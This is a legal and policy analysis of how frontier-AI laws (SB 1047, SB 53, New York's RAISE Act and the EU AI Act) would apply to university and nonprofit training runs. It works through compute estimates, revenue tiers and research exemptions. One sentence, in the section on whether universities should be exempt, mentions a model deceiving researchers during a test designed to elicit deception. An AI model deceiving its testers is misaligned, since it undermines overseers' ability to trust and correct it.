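Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to correct the weights. The Commission's guidelines give this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only those.

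Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509* reports that the original Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* reports that Apertus 1.5 continues the same training with another 2 trillion tokens. California, New York and the EU all count a developer's later training toward the model's total, so the total for Apertus 1.5 includes the original's operations as well as its own.

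The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, is unusual in training large models under a university's own name. Its K2-V2 is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, pretrained on 12 trillion tokens (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *latest open artifacts 17 nvidia arcee*). *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six more models that the university's K2 Team released in November 2026. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters, but it uses fewer than 24 billion of them at a time.

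*Jais 3* (2026), which describes a set of Arabic-focused models built on K2-Horizon, reports 21.9 trillion pretraining tokens for the 32-billion-parameter version and 15.1 trillion for the largest. The K2 Team then added about 1.9 trillion tokens of midtraining. Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 32B on only 5.9 trillion tokens, according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*.

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations (estimate) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 | Cost on H100s at $2 an hour |
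|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Swiss AI Initiative | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% | 7.1% | $9.9 million |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss AI Initiative | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6.3% | $8.8 million |
| K2-V2 | MBZUAI | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 | 50% | 5.0% | $7.0 million |
| K2-Horizon 32B | MBZUAI | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 | 46% | 4.6% | $6.4 million |
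| K2-Horizon 375B | MBZUAI | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% | 2.4% | $3.3 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | 32 billion | 5.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% | 1.1% | $1.6 million |

The operations and costs are estimates, and the costs are market values, not what the developers paid. They cover only the final run, not the experiments before it.

These runs are small by industry standards. Qwen3-8B, a company's model, has a quarter of Olmo 3 32B's parameters, but training it took 1.7 × 10^24 operations by *ÜberWeb*'s calculation because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

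The two K2-Horizon rows look odd at first. The 375B model has more than ten times as many parameters as the 32B model but took about half the operations, because most of its parameters are idle on any given token and it read less text. If somebody at the university put all 376 billion of the main network's parameters into the formula, the answer would be 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the EU threshold. A group that made this mistake could end up notifying the Commission about a model that was nowhere near the line. (All six K2-Horizon models together come to about 9.2 × 10^24 operations, and the laws count each model separately.)

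The estimates are probably somewhat low. The formula ignores the work of comparing each token with earlier tokens, which grows with text length, and K2-Horizon's later training used passages of up to 512,000 tokens. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program scores the results. The K2-V2 and Olmo 3 rows cover only pretraining. But K2-Horizon 32B's actual compute would have to be more than twice its estimate to reach 10^25 operations. Apertus 1.5's would have to be 14 times its estimate to reach the American threshold of 10^26, and no plausible correction is that large.

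The compute used to generate synthetic data could matter more in Europe. Other models generated about 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining data. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if those models averaged 100 billion active parameters (an invented figure), they would have used 2 × 10^24 operations, nearly as much as training the 375B model. Under the Commission's guidelines, MBZUAI does not have to count this compute because it has published the data, but a lab that kept its synthetic data private would have to.

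The largest academic runs are only slightly below the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, and adding 30% to the estimate for Apertus 1.5 gives 9.3 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training the model on another 7 trillion tokens would take it to 10^25. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on as many tokens as K2-Horizon 32B would reach almost exactly the threshold. Academic groups have already trained a model of that size and trained on that many tokens, but in different projects.

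Such a model would be one of many. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months.

Academic models already exceed a lower European threshold. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose once its training passes 10^23 operations, and even Olmo 3 32B used about 11 times that. Developers who place such models on the EU market need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, even if the models are open-source. The Act's safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk.

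The Commission had proposed a different figure in its public consultation, citing several examples below 10^23. It dropped those examples because academic groups and research nonprofits had trained them purely for research, and it did not consider them representative of models the Act should cover.

### Donated computing and the "average market price"

Many academic groups, including the Swiss group and Ai2, use public or donated computing. This makes no difference under SB 53, the final RAISE Act or the EU Act, whose compute thresholds depend only on the number of operations.

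Donated compute would have counted in full under SB 1047, but New York's original wording was less clear. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute", but calculated it from average published prices. A university with donated chips could have argued that it had incurred no cost. That argument looks weak, since the calculation didn't depend on what the university actually paid, and the 2026 amendments have made it moot.

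A more serious complaint about cost thresholds is that the "average market price" is uncertain. SB 1047 named no index or agency to supply it. Cloud companies typically charge one price for an hour on demand, a lower one for a long reservation, and others in private deals. The bill did not specify which of these to average, or whether to include prices outside the United States. The original RAISE text was more precise because it used published American prices and counted only the final training run. Published prices can still be well above what a large customer pays.

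The example lab needs about 83 million H100-hours. If it had assessed the market price at $1.10 an hour, the run would have been valued at $92 million and SB 1047 would not have applied. At $1.80 an hour, the run would have been valued at $150 million, and the maximum penalty for a first serious violation would have been $15 million. At $3, those figures would have been $250 million and $25 million. The lab would have had to choose a price before training and defend it if the state disagreed.

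The complaint is fair, but it doesn't matter much for existing academic groups. By the estimate above, Apertus 1.5 took about 5 million H100-hours, so each hour would have to cost $20 for the run to reach $100 million. Even then, the model would fall far short of the operations condition.

California has since moved away from this kind of test. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check. A threshold based on market prices makes both difficult.

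### Building on another developer's model

Few universities train large models from scratch, but many adapt models that companies have released. Under SB 1047, a university that did this would have become a developer only if its fine-tuning exceeded both 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million in cost.

Ordinary academic fine-tuning falls far short of 3 × 10^25 operations. That is more than four times the compute used for the entire training of Apertus 1.5. To reach it with a 70-billion-parameter model, a group would have to fine-tune on about 71 trillion tokens, three times as many as K2-Horizon 32B was trained on in total. On H100s at $2 an hour, that much compute costs about $42 million, so the operations condition would have been harder to meet than the cost condition.

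On the most natural reading of SB 53, a professor who fine-tunes a company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer. Suppose a company releases the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a professor fine-tunes it with another 10^21. The statute has no separate compute threshold for fine-tuning and adds later fine-tuning to the original run, so the professor's version may well be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and only the company used that much.

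This is somewhat uncertain, because the clause that sets the threshold also requires developers to count the original run. A regulator might argue that a group inherits the earlier operations along with the weights. Under that reading, any student who used a weekend of computer time on a large enough open-weight model would be a frontier developer, and the words about the person's own use would have almost no effect. New York's law has the same wording, so the same argument applies there.

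Splitting a large run among several institutions might not avoid the threshold. New York defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and a consortium training one model seems to fit that definition. If two universities each contributed 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model, they would probably count as one developer that had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The EU rule is stricter and could plausibly apply to an academic group. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

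Companies often don't publish how much compute they used to train a model, so a group modifying one may be unable to know or estimate the figure. The Commission then substitutes a third of the legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost $4.6 million on H100s at $2 an hour. The two Apertus models, K2-V2 and K2-Horizon 32B each took more compute than that. So a consortium with the Swiss group's resources could come under the EU's heaviest duties if it used those resources to modify a company's open-weight model instead of training its own.

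It could also happen with an academic base model. When a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission counts the earlier training toward the new model's total. Suppose a university gave Apertus 1.5 another 3 × 10^24 operations of training. That is more than a third of the original training compute, so the university would become a provider, and the total would be just over 10^25. The university would have supplied about $4 million worth of computing and inherited the rest. California's wording appears to rule out this result.

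These cases would take trillions of tokens, far more than most adaptation projects use. The Commission expects few modifications to pass its one-third test for now. The developers of Jais 3 built on the existing weights of K2-Horizon models and raised average scores on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points over those models. None of the starting models reached 10^25 operations.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger model's output. It lets a group with little computing power copy some of the abilities of a much more expensive model, so a threshold based only on the smaller model's training can miss a capable system.

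The RAISE Act originally had a clause on distilled models, which the 2026 amendments removed. A distilled model would have counted as a frontier model if it had cost more than $5 million in computing and the larger model it was distilled from had passed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. At $2 an hour per H100, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, fewer than several of the academic runs in the table used.

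Even the original clause would probably not have covered a university. The duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so one distilled model at $5 million or $10 million would not have been enough. The original bill also had an academic exemption.

K2-V2 comes closest to the kind of academic project that the clause described. Brand and Lambert report that MBZUAI generated its fine-tuning data with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, and by the estimate above, K2-V2's computing was worth about $7 million. But the clause would have applied only if gpt-oss-120B had itself taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Even if all of its roughly 120 billion parameters were active for every token, that would have required about 139 trillion training tokens, which is implausible for a model of its size.

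Under the current American laws, a distilled model is covered only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. The EU guidelines also exclude the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. They count the compute used to generate the larger model's answers only if the resulting data stays private, so a university can lower its total by publishing its distillation data.

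## Revenue tests, legal form and exemptions for universities

A university that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations might not have the same duties as a company that did. California and New York both reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to a table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York also exempts academic research at universities in the state, while California has no broad exemption of this kind. The example lab's model could bring heavy duties, light ones or none depending on who trained it and where, though it would be equally dangerous in every case.

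### How the revenue test reached $500 million

As drafted in early July 2025, SB 53 applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their income. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes an amendment that added a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The committee's explanation did not mention universities.

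That threshold would have determined whether a developer had all of the bill's developer duties or none of them. By September the bill had two tiers. The upper one started at $500 million in revenue, and developers with less had light duties instead of none. In its analysis that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase in the threshold among several changes meant to answer the bill's opponents.

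The change from the July draft to the final law could reduce a nonprofit's duties or add to them, depending on its revenue. Ai2 took in $206 million in 2024, so if it had trained a covered model, it would have had every duty under the July draft but only the light ones under the final law. A nonprofit with $30 million in revenue would have gone from no duties to light ones.

The example lab shows how much the lower threshold depended on what counted as revenue. As a standalone nonprofit, it would have had no duties under the July draft if only its $30 million budget counted, and all of them if the $150 million in donated computing counted too. Under the final law, it is in the lower tier either way.

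The National Law Review reports that Governor Hochul negotiated New York's switch from a spending test to this revenue test so that the two states would share a "unified benchmark". Leaving aside New York's academic exemption, both versions of the example lab would have had the same status under the spending test, but they have different statuses under the revenue test.

The tiers also determine who can face a fine. Under the amended New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, and SB 53's penalty clause has the same limit. The standalone nonprofit would therefore have legal duties in both states but no fine under either law for ignoring them. (It would still be unwise to ignore them, if only because funders and courts might notice.)

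### What counts as revenue

Neither state defines "gross revenues". A university could argue that the phrase means only income from sales, such as tuition and patient fees, and not grants or gifts. But "gross" suggests everything that comes in before expenses. The test isn't limited to income from AI, so money from dormitories and football tickets would also count.

A rich university, such as the example one with $6 billion in revenue, would almost certainly be in the upper tier however a court defined revenue. Harvard's financial report for the year to June 2024 shows operating revenue of about $6.5 billion, including roughly $1.4 billion from students and $1 billion for sponsored research. Either of those alone is well over $500 million. The definition could matter to a smaller institution, such as one with $700 million in total revenue, of which $250 million is grants and gifts.

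Whether a hospital's revenue counts toward a university's total depends on who controls the hospital. Both laws count the revenue of "affiliates", meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Stanford University is the sole corporate member of Stanford Health Care, so the hospital's billions in revenue would count toward Stanford's total. Harvard does not control its main teaching hospitals, so their revenue would not count toward Harvard's. Both universities would be over the threshold anyway, but a smaller university could cross it solely because of its hospital's revenue.

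Affiliates are a bigger risk for a standalone nonprofit. If a founder controls both the example lab and a software company with $1 billion in sales, the two are affiliates, and the lab is a large frontier developer despite its $30 million budget.

Funding a lab is not the same as controlling it, but some foundations do both. If the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology controlled Ai2, and investment gains counted as revenue, a 10% return would add $310 million to Ai2's $206 million and take the pair to $516 million. (This ignores grants from one to the other, which group accounts would normally cancel out. Ai2 would also have to train a covered model before any of it mattered.)

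Under US accounting rules, a nonprofit generally records an unconditional pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it, even if the money arrives over many years. If the legal test follows the accounts, a $600 million pledge payable over ten years would put a lab in the upper tier for only one year, because both laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year. The lab would still receive $60 million from the gift in each of the ten years.

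### Public universities and the word "person"

SB 1047 probably left out public campuses. The American laws place their duties on a "person", and the bill defined that term with a list that included corporations and ended in "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental. That would exclude the University of California, even though it is legally a corporation, the Regents of the University of California.

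New York's current law has the same definition, according to the New York State Senate's text. That definition alone probably excludes the State University of New York and public universities in other states from the RAISE Act, so they would not need an academic exemption.

SB 53 does not define "person" in AGORA's archived text. The law is part of California's Business and Professions Code, whose general provisions don't define the term either, at least in the version in Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009). A court would therefore have to rely on general rules for interpreting California statutes.

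Under the main rule, which favors public universities, general words in a statute don't cover government agencies unless the legislature clearly includes them. Justice Corrigan (2024) restated the rule in *Stone v. Alameda Health System*, a case about whether a public hospital authority owed its workers meal and rest breaks. The rule has an exception where covering the agency would not interfere with sovereign powers, meaning powers that belong to government as such. Corrigan stressed that both the rule and the exception are only aids for working out what the legislature intended. The hospital authority won, partly because the relevant definition of "person" listed the kinds of organization people usually think of as private, whereas SB 53 has no such list.

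The University of California has already lost one case because of this exception. The university had lent money to a couple against their royalties from oil and gas land in Texas. The couple sued under usury laws that applied to any "person, company, association or corporation". Chief Justice Wright (1976), in *Regents of University of California v. Superior Court*, held that these laws covered the university, because a university that lends out its endowment is acting like any private investor.

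A court could apply the same reasoning to training a language model, which companies and private universities also do. But Wright distinguished the university's investments from its educational decisions and left open whether the educational decisions were immune. Research is much closer to education than a loan against oil royalties is.

The university also has unusual independence under California's constitution, but the legislature could probably still regulate its AI research. In *San Francisco Labor Council v. Regents of University of California*, Justice Clark (1980) held that the legislature could not make the university pay prevailing local wages. He also confirmed that general regulations for private people and companies, such as workers' compensation, can apply to the university. SB 53 is more like workers' compensation than like a wage rule written for one university.

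There is little evidence of what the legislature intended. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's limit to nongovernmental organizations, which might suggest that legislators wanted to include public bodies. But in a statement in the July committee analysis, Senator Wiener described SB 53 as applying only to "AI companies" that had trained a large enough model. A court could reasonably decide either way, so a public university planning a training run this large shouldn't assume the law doesn't cover it. If the University of California were covered, it would be in the upper tier, because the Regents are one corporation with more than $50 billion in yearly revenue across all the campuses and hospitals.

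A public university that sets up a lab as a separate nonprofit could also lose its governmental status for that lab. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Found* (2006), which concerned a similar arrangement in schools, the Supreme Court of California held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act, but that charter schools and the organizations operating them were, even though the law treats charter schools as part of the public system.

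### New York's academic exemption

The New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they are "engaging in academic research regarding artificial intelligence models". It also exempts the Empire AI consortium (New York universities and research institutions that share a computing center in Buffalo) and a related institute. The exemption for Empire AI is not limited to research.

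A nonprofit lab like Ai2 or EleutherAI does not qualify for this exemption because it isn't an accredited college or university. If a New York university and a nonprofit trained a covered model together, the university's research would be exempt, but the nonprofit would still have to show that it was not a frontier developer.

The exemption also leaves out private universities outside New York, and the law can easily apply to them. It covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and once the example lab posts its weights, someone in New York will presumably run them. The lab would then be a large frontier developer if it were part of Stanford, even though its research would be exempt if it were part of Columbia. The definition of "person" excludes public universities in other states, which leaves the private ones there in an oddly bad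 position.

To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Privately held companies are asked on the form to list everyone who owns 5% or more, but a private university has no owners to list.

An excluded university might challenge this unequal treatment in court. The US Constitution limits how far a state may favor its own institutions over those of other states, and the university's nonprofit status wouldn't necessarily defeat its claim. In 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down a Maine property tax exemption that favored charities serving mostly Maine residents. A Boston university with a Manhattan campus might have an easier argument, that it is already "in New York state".

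The phrase "academic research" is harder to interpret because the law doesn't define it. It surely covers training a model to study how it learns and publishing the results, but not running the finished model as a paid service. Posting the weights for anyone to download is somewhere in between. Computer scientists often publish weights with a paper so that others can check the work, so the release can be seen as part of the research. But a model that millions of people download to write emails is also a product, even if it's free.

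The words "to the extent" suggest that a university could be exempt for some of its work with a model and covered for the rest. The example lab might train and study its model under the exemption, then need to publish a transparency report before the general public could use it. That seems sensible, but it would also mean that the exemption does little for downloadable models, the most common kind of academic model.

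Company-funded work probably qualifies if the university is really doing research, since the exemption doesn't mention funding. The work is harder to call academic if the company picks the design, keeps the results secret and owns the weights. The research must also be "regarding artificial intelligence models", so on a literal reading, a chemistry department that trains a general-purpose model to study chemistry might not qualify. I doubt a regulator would insist on that reading.

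Under the version of the bill that the legislature passed in 2025, if a developer transferred all its rights in a model, the new owner took over the developer's duties. The final law has no such clause, and it defines a frontier developer as someone who trained the model. A New York university could therefore train a covered model as exempt research and then transfer it to a startup, which would not be a frontier developer unless it did enough training of its own. The state could argue that preparing a model for sale was never academic research, but it would have to prove that about work the university had already finished.

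The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that New York University and Cornell belonged to the AI Alliance, a group that called the bill "unworkable" in a June letter to lawmakers and later advertised against it. Membership doesn't prove that either university agreed with the campaign. But a university could have reason to oppose a law that exempts it if it relies on models from companies that the law covers.

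### Research and release in Europe

The EU AI Act exempts research by anyone, including companies. Article 2 excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and, separately, research and development on any model before it reaches the market. Public universities get no special treatment, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and other public bodies.

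The research exclusions therefore apply while the example lab trains its model and studies it internally. Once the lab posts the weights for anyone to use, it can no longer easily claim that research is the model's sole purpose. The Act treats a free download as placing a model on the market if the supply takes place "in the course of a commercial activity".

A university may be able to argue that it does not meet that condition. EU guidance on product rules says that a nonprofit can carry on a commercial activity, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies the product and what it intends. A single release under a research-only license looks less commercial than a series of models that businesses may use. The Swiss group did not rely on this argument with Apertus, and published documents for the EU's transparency rules alongside the model.

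Europe also has no revenue threshold for its systemic-risk duties, so both versions of the example lab would have them after a commercial release. The results for a lab with this model come out as follows:

| Law | Private university with $6 billion in revenue | Standalone nonprofit | Public university |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered | Covered | Probably outside |
| SB 53 | Upper tier | Lower tier | Unclear, upper tier if covered |
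| RAISE Act, university in New York | Exempt for academic research, otherwise upper tier | Lower tier | Probably outside |
| RAISE Act, university elsewhere | Upper tier | Lower tier | Probably outside |
| EU AI Act, after a commercial release | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### Whether universities should be exempt

Universities can make a good argument that a lab's obligations should be proportionate to its own resources rather than the whole university's revenue. The example university takes in $6 billion, but most of that already pays for teaching, medical care and research that donors or agencies have specified, and the lab has $30 million. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to keep the upper tier focused on "well-resourced" developers, and a lab that depends on donated chips doesn't obviously fit. The state could answer that the university chose to take on a $150 million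 training run and can afford a compliance team too. That seems right for the richest universities, but less so for one that crosses $500 million because it owns a hospital.

Public benefit is a weaker reason for a blanket exemption. Academic groups often publish data and methods that companies keep secret, and outsiders can learn a lot from them. But the American laws already protect some ordinary research without exempting whole institutions. In both states, giving a model to another group mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so it doesn't trigger a transparency report. If a model deceives researchers during a test designed to elicit deception, that isn't a reportable incident either. A university would need a broader exemption mainly for activities that look less like research.

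The case against exemptions is that a terrorist can do as much with a university's model as with a company's if the two have the same abilities and safeguards. Releasing a model's weights openly makes this worse, because nobody can recall them. Good intentions and a tax exemption might make a developer less likely to rush out a dangerous model, but academics compete for publications and prestige, which can also reward speed.

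An exemption would also give companies a reason to move work into universities. A company could fund a professor, let the university train the model, and collect the results. New York's lack of a transfer clause makes this more attractive. Legislators could close most of this loophole by applying the duties to whoever controls the model at release, without applying them to internal research.

OpenAI is the usual example of the risk in exempting nonprofits. It started as a nonprofit in December 2015 and created a for-profit arm in March 2019. A simple nonprofit exemption would have covered it for more than three years, including in February 2019, when it announced its GPT-2 language model and initially held back the full version because of concerns about misuse.

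The example is limited evidence, because GPT-2 was far too small to meet the thresholds in any current frontier law. By the time OpenAI trained models that concerned legislators, it had a for-profit arm that an exemption could easily have excluded. The history does show that an organization can change its legal form much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, so an exemption would need to end when the organization or an affiliate starts selling access to its models.

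In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise legislators to decide what a rule is for and then pick a threshold that fits. Li co-led the report, Gonzalez advised on it and Stoica reviewed a draft, so three of SB 1047's academic critics had some part in it. A developer's revenue is nearly irrelevant to finding dangerous models, but it makes sense as a threshold if the aim is to avoid bankrupting small developers. Even then, it fits companies better than universities.

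SB 53's two tiers are a compromise between these aims. They are better than a complete exemption for nonprofits because nonprofits must still report serious incidents to the state. But they work badly for a small lab inside a rich university. A test based on the lab's own budget rather than the university's revenue would fit better, though it would give universities an incentive to split their AI work among several small labs.

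### Spending on AI research as an alternative

A revenue test also misses some well-funded developers. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product to sell. Investment isn't revenue, so a company like that could train a frontier model and stay in SB 53's lower tier.

One alternative is a test based on a developer's research spending. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating large AI developers as organizations instead of regulating individual models, with research spending as a possible trigger. In July 2025, Anthropic suggested a test based on either revenue or spending, with example thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual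 spending on research and development or capital investment.

Which institutions a pure $1 billion spending test covered would depend on which research counted. The example lab's budget and donated computing come to $180 million, so a test limited to AI research would exclude the nonprofit, and it would exclude the university too unless the university had other very large AI projects. A test that counted all research could cover a university because of its medical school. Johns Hopkins, for instance, spends more than $3 billion a year on research across all fields. Anthropic's revenue figure would cover the example university in any case, and it would cover the nonprofit if the donated computing counted as revenue.

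A spending test would also raise the same doubt about donated computing as New York's original cost test did, because on a literal reading the example lab has spent nothing on it.

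## How academic groups could come into scope later

No academic group has trained a model with 10^26 operations, but one could become a frontier developer in the next few years. Public funders could pay for much larger academic training runs. Legislators could also lower the compute threshold or replace it with a test of what a model can do, and either change might cover academic groups even if they spend no more on computing than they do now.

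### Li's argument about public investment

Li raised the first possibility in her Fortune essay. Academic models were below SB 1047's threshold when she wrote, but she warned that the bill would cover them "if we were to rebalance investment" between private and public AI. Li wants that rebalancing and had been urging President Biden to adopt a "moonshot mentality" toward AI, so in her view the bill would have penalized universities for catching up with industry.

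She was right that SB 1047 would have covered a private university with enough computing power. But she infers the size of a single training run from total public investment, and a government can increase one without the other. If it divides $2 billion among a thousand research groups, each gets $2 million, which buys about 1.4 × 10^24 operations on H100s at $2 an hour, or 1.4% of the American threshold. A single group that receives $150 million can cross the threshold with one model.

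The largest academic training run so far, for Apertus 1.5, would have to be about 14 times larger to reach 10^26 operations. If a dollar buys 40% more operations each year, a group with the Swiss project's budget would reach that level in about eight years, or in about two and a half if its budget also doubled every year. With a flat budget, it would reach Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a year.

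Li's worry is most convincing for groups that receive computing time but little other support. Public programs often give researchers time on a machine instead of money for lawyers and security staff. A university lab could therefore end up, much like the example lab, with as much computing power as a company but only the administrative staff of a physics department.

The bill's supporters also wanted more academic computing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March 2024 version, describes the plan for CalCompute and a rule requiring operators of large clusters to publish uniform prices, with an exception that let them give academic institutions free or discounted access. If these provisions had worked very well, the bill might have helped universities become covered developers for the first time.

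### Public computing in late 2026

CalCompute is still a long way from training a model. SB 53 set up a consortium to design the cluster, with the University of California as its intended home, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). The design work depends on an appropriation from the legislature, and the design isn't due until January 1, 2027.

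Empire AI, the New York consortium, already has a computing center. Governor Hochul announced the consortium in January 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money. One run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, roughly a third of that sum, and the members also have many other projects to support. New York exempted Empire AI from the RAISE Act, so Li's dilemma doesn't arise for it under New York law. Other legislatures that fund academic computing could exempt it too.

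The main national program in the United States is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot has divided computing from federal agencies and companies among hundreds of projects. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. One run over the American threshold would take a third of that annual budget, which would be hard to justify to the other researchers waiting for computing time.

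Some public machines are large enough, though. The table shows how long one project would need an entire machine, assuming the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

| Machine | Chips | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752, H100 class | 27 days | 9 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000, H100 class | 12 days | 4 months |
| Equinox, Argonne National Laboratory (announced October 2025) | 10,000 Blackwell | 13 days | 4 months |
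| Solstice, Argonne National Laboratory (announced October 2025) | 100,000 Blackwell | 1.3 days | 13 days |
| One EU "AI gigafactory" (planned) | About 100,000, assumed to be Blackwell class | 1.3 days | 13 days |

(These times are optimistic, because chips fail and very large clusters are hard to keep busy.)

The Swiss group would need all of Alps for nine months to reach the American threshold, and the other scientists who use it would object. On a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, the same run would take two weeks, which a government could plausibly set aside for a flagship national model. The European Commission wants companies as well as researchers to use the gigafactories, so academics won't get all of the capacity. But if the gigafactories or Solstice open as planned, public researchers will have enough hardware to reach 10^26 operations. Whether they do will depend on whether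 a funder chooses to train one very large model or hundreds of small ones.

Such a project would also raise the question of who the developer is. The University of Chicago, for instance, runs Argonne for the Department of Energy through a company it controls. If Argonne's own staff trained a frontier model, California might have to decide whether the developer was that company or, in substance, the federal government, which a state has little power to regulate. If it was the company, the university's revenue would count as an affiliate's.

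### A definition based on performance

A law can also cover academic groups whose models perform well, even if they used little computing to train them. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 had a performance test that covered models expected to have "similar performance capabilities" to a model trained with 10^26 operations, as measured by common benchmarks. The legislature deleted the test in June.

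Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many models and tests on a single scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer who wants to match a 10^26-operation model from two years earlier needs:

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations

That costs about $3.9 million on H100s at $2 an hour. Apertus 1.5, K2-V2 and K2-Horizon 32B all took more computing than this, so in principle several academic groups could already train such a model.

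The result is very sensitive to the yearly gain:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Cost after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $15 million |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $3.9 million |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | $1.4 million |

A group with the Swiss consortium's computing could match the older model after about 18 months with a sixfold yearly gain, or after nearly two and a half years with a threefold one. The difference is about a year, so the size of the gain matters less than whether academic groups get it at all.

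### What the sixfold estimate assumes

The calculation assumes that universities know what the best companies know, but much of the efficiency gain comes from better data and from training methods that companies keep secret. Open-weight releases and published training recipes reduce this problem but probably don't remove it.

The original Apertus suggests that the lag can be large. It has as many parameters as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and was trained on about as much text, so its training took about the same number of operations. Swiss AI released it 14 months after Meta released Llama. With a sixfold yearly gain, Apertus should have performed like a 2024 model trained with about eight times as many operations. In Swiss AI's published scores on general language tests, the two models were roughly level. This is only one case, and the comparison is not entirely fair, because Swiss AI left out data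 whose owners had objected and spent much of the training on languages that these tests mostly don't cover. Still, it is a reason not to assume that academic groups get the full gain.

Smaller runs may also benefit less from the same discovery. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A national consortium using 3 × 10^24 operations would be near the top of that range and get most of the benefit, but a single university department would not.

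A legal test of "similar performance" on a benchmark that has become too easy would cover models that are not really similar. Two models can both score 95% on such a benchmark even if one is much more capable. A group can also train its model on material that resembles the test questions. This normally makes the model look better than it is, and under SB 1047 the higher score would also have brought the group legal duties.

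Finally, the calculation compares a new model with an old one, and the bill's wording left it unclear whether this was the right comparison. The definition originally included the words "in 2024". According to a footnote in the committee's analysis, those words had stayed in the bill by mistake, and Senator Wiener agreed to remove them. If the definition meant whatever 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, that performance would stay fixed, and matching it would get cheaper every year. Without the date, it could also mean whatever 10^26 operations can achieve today. A university with the same methods as the leading companies would then need 10^26 operations to reach that performance, so the performance clause would add almost nothing to the compute threshold. A university one year behind would need 6 × 10^26 operations.

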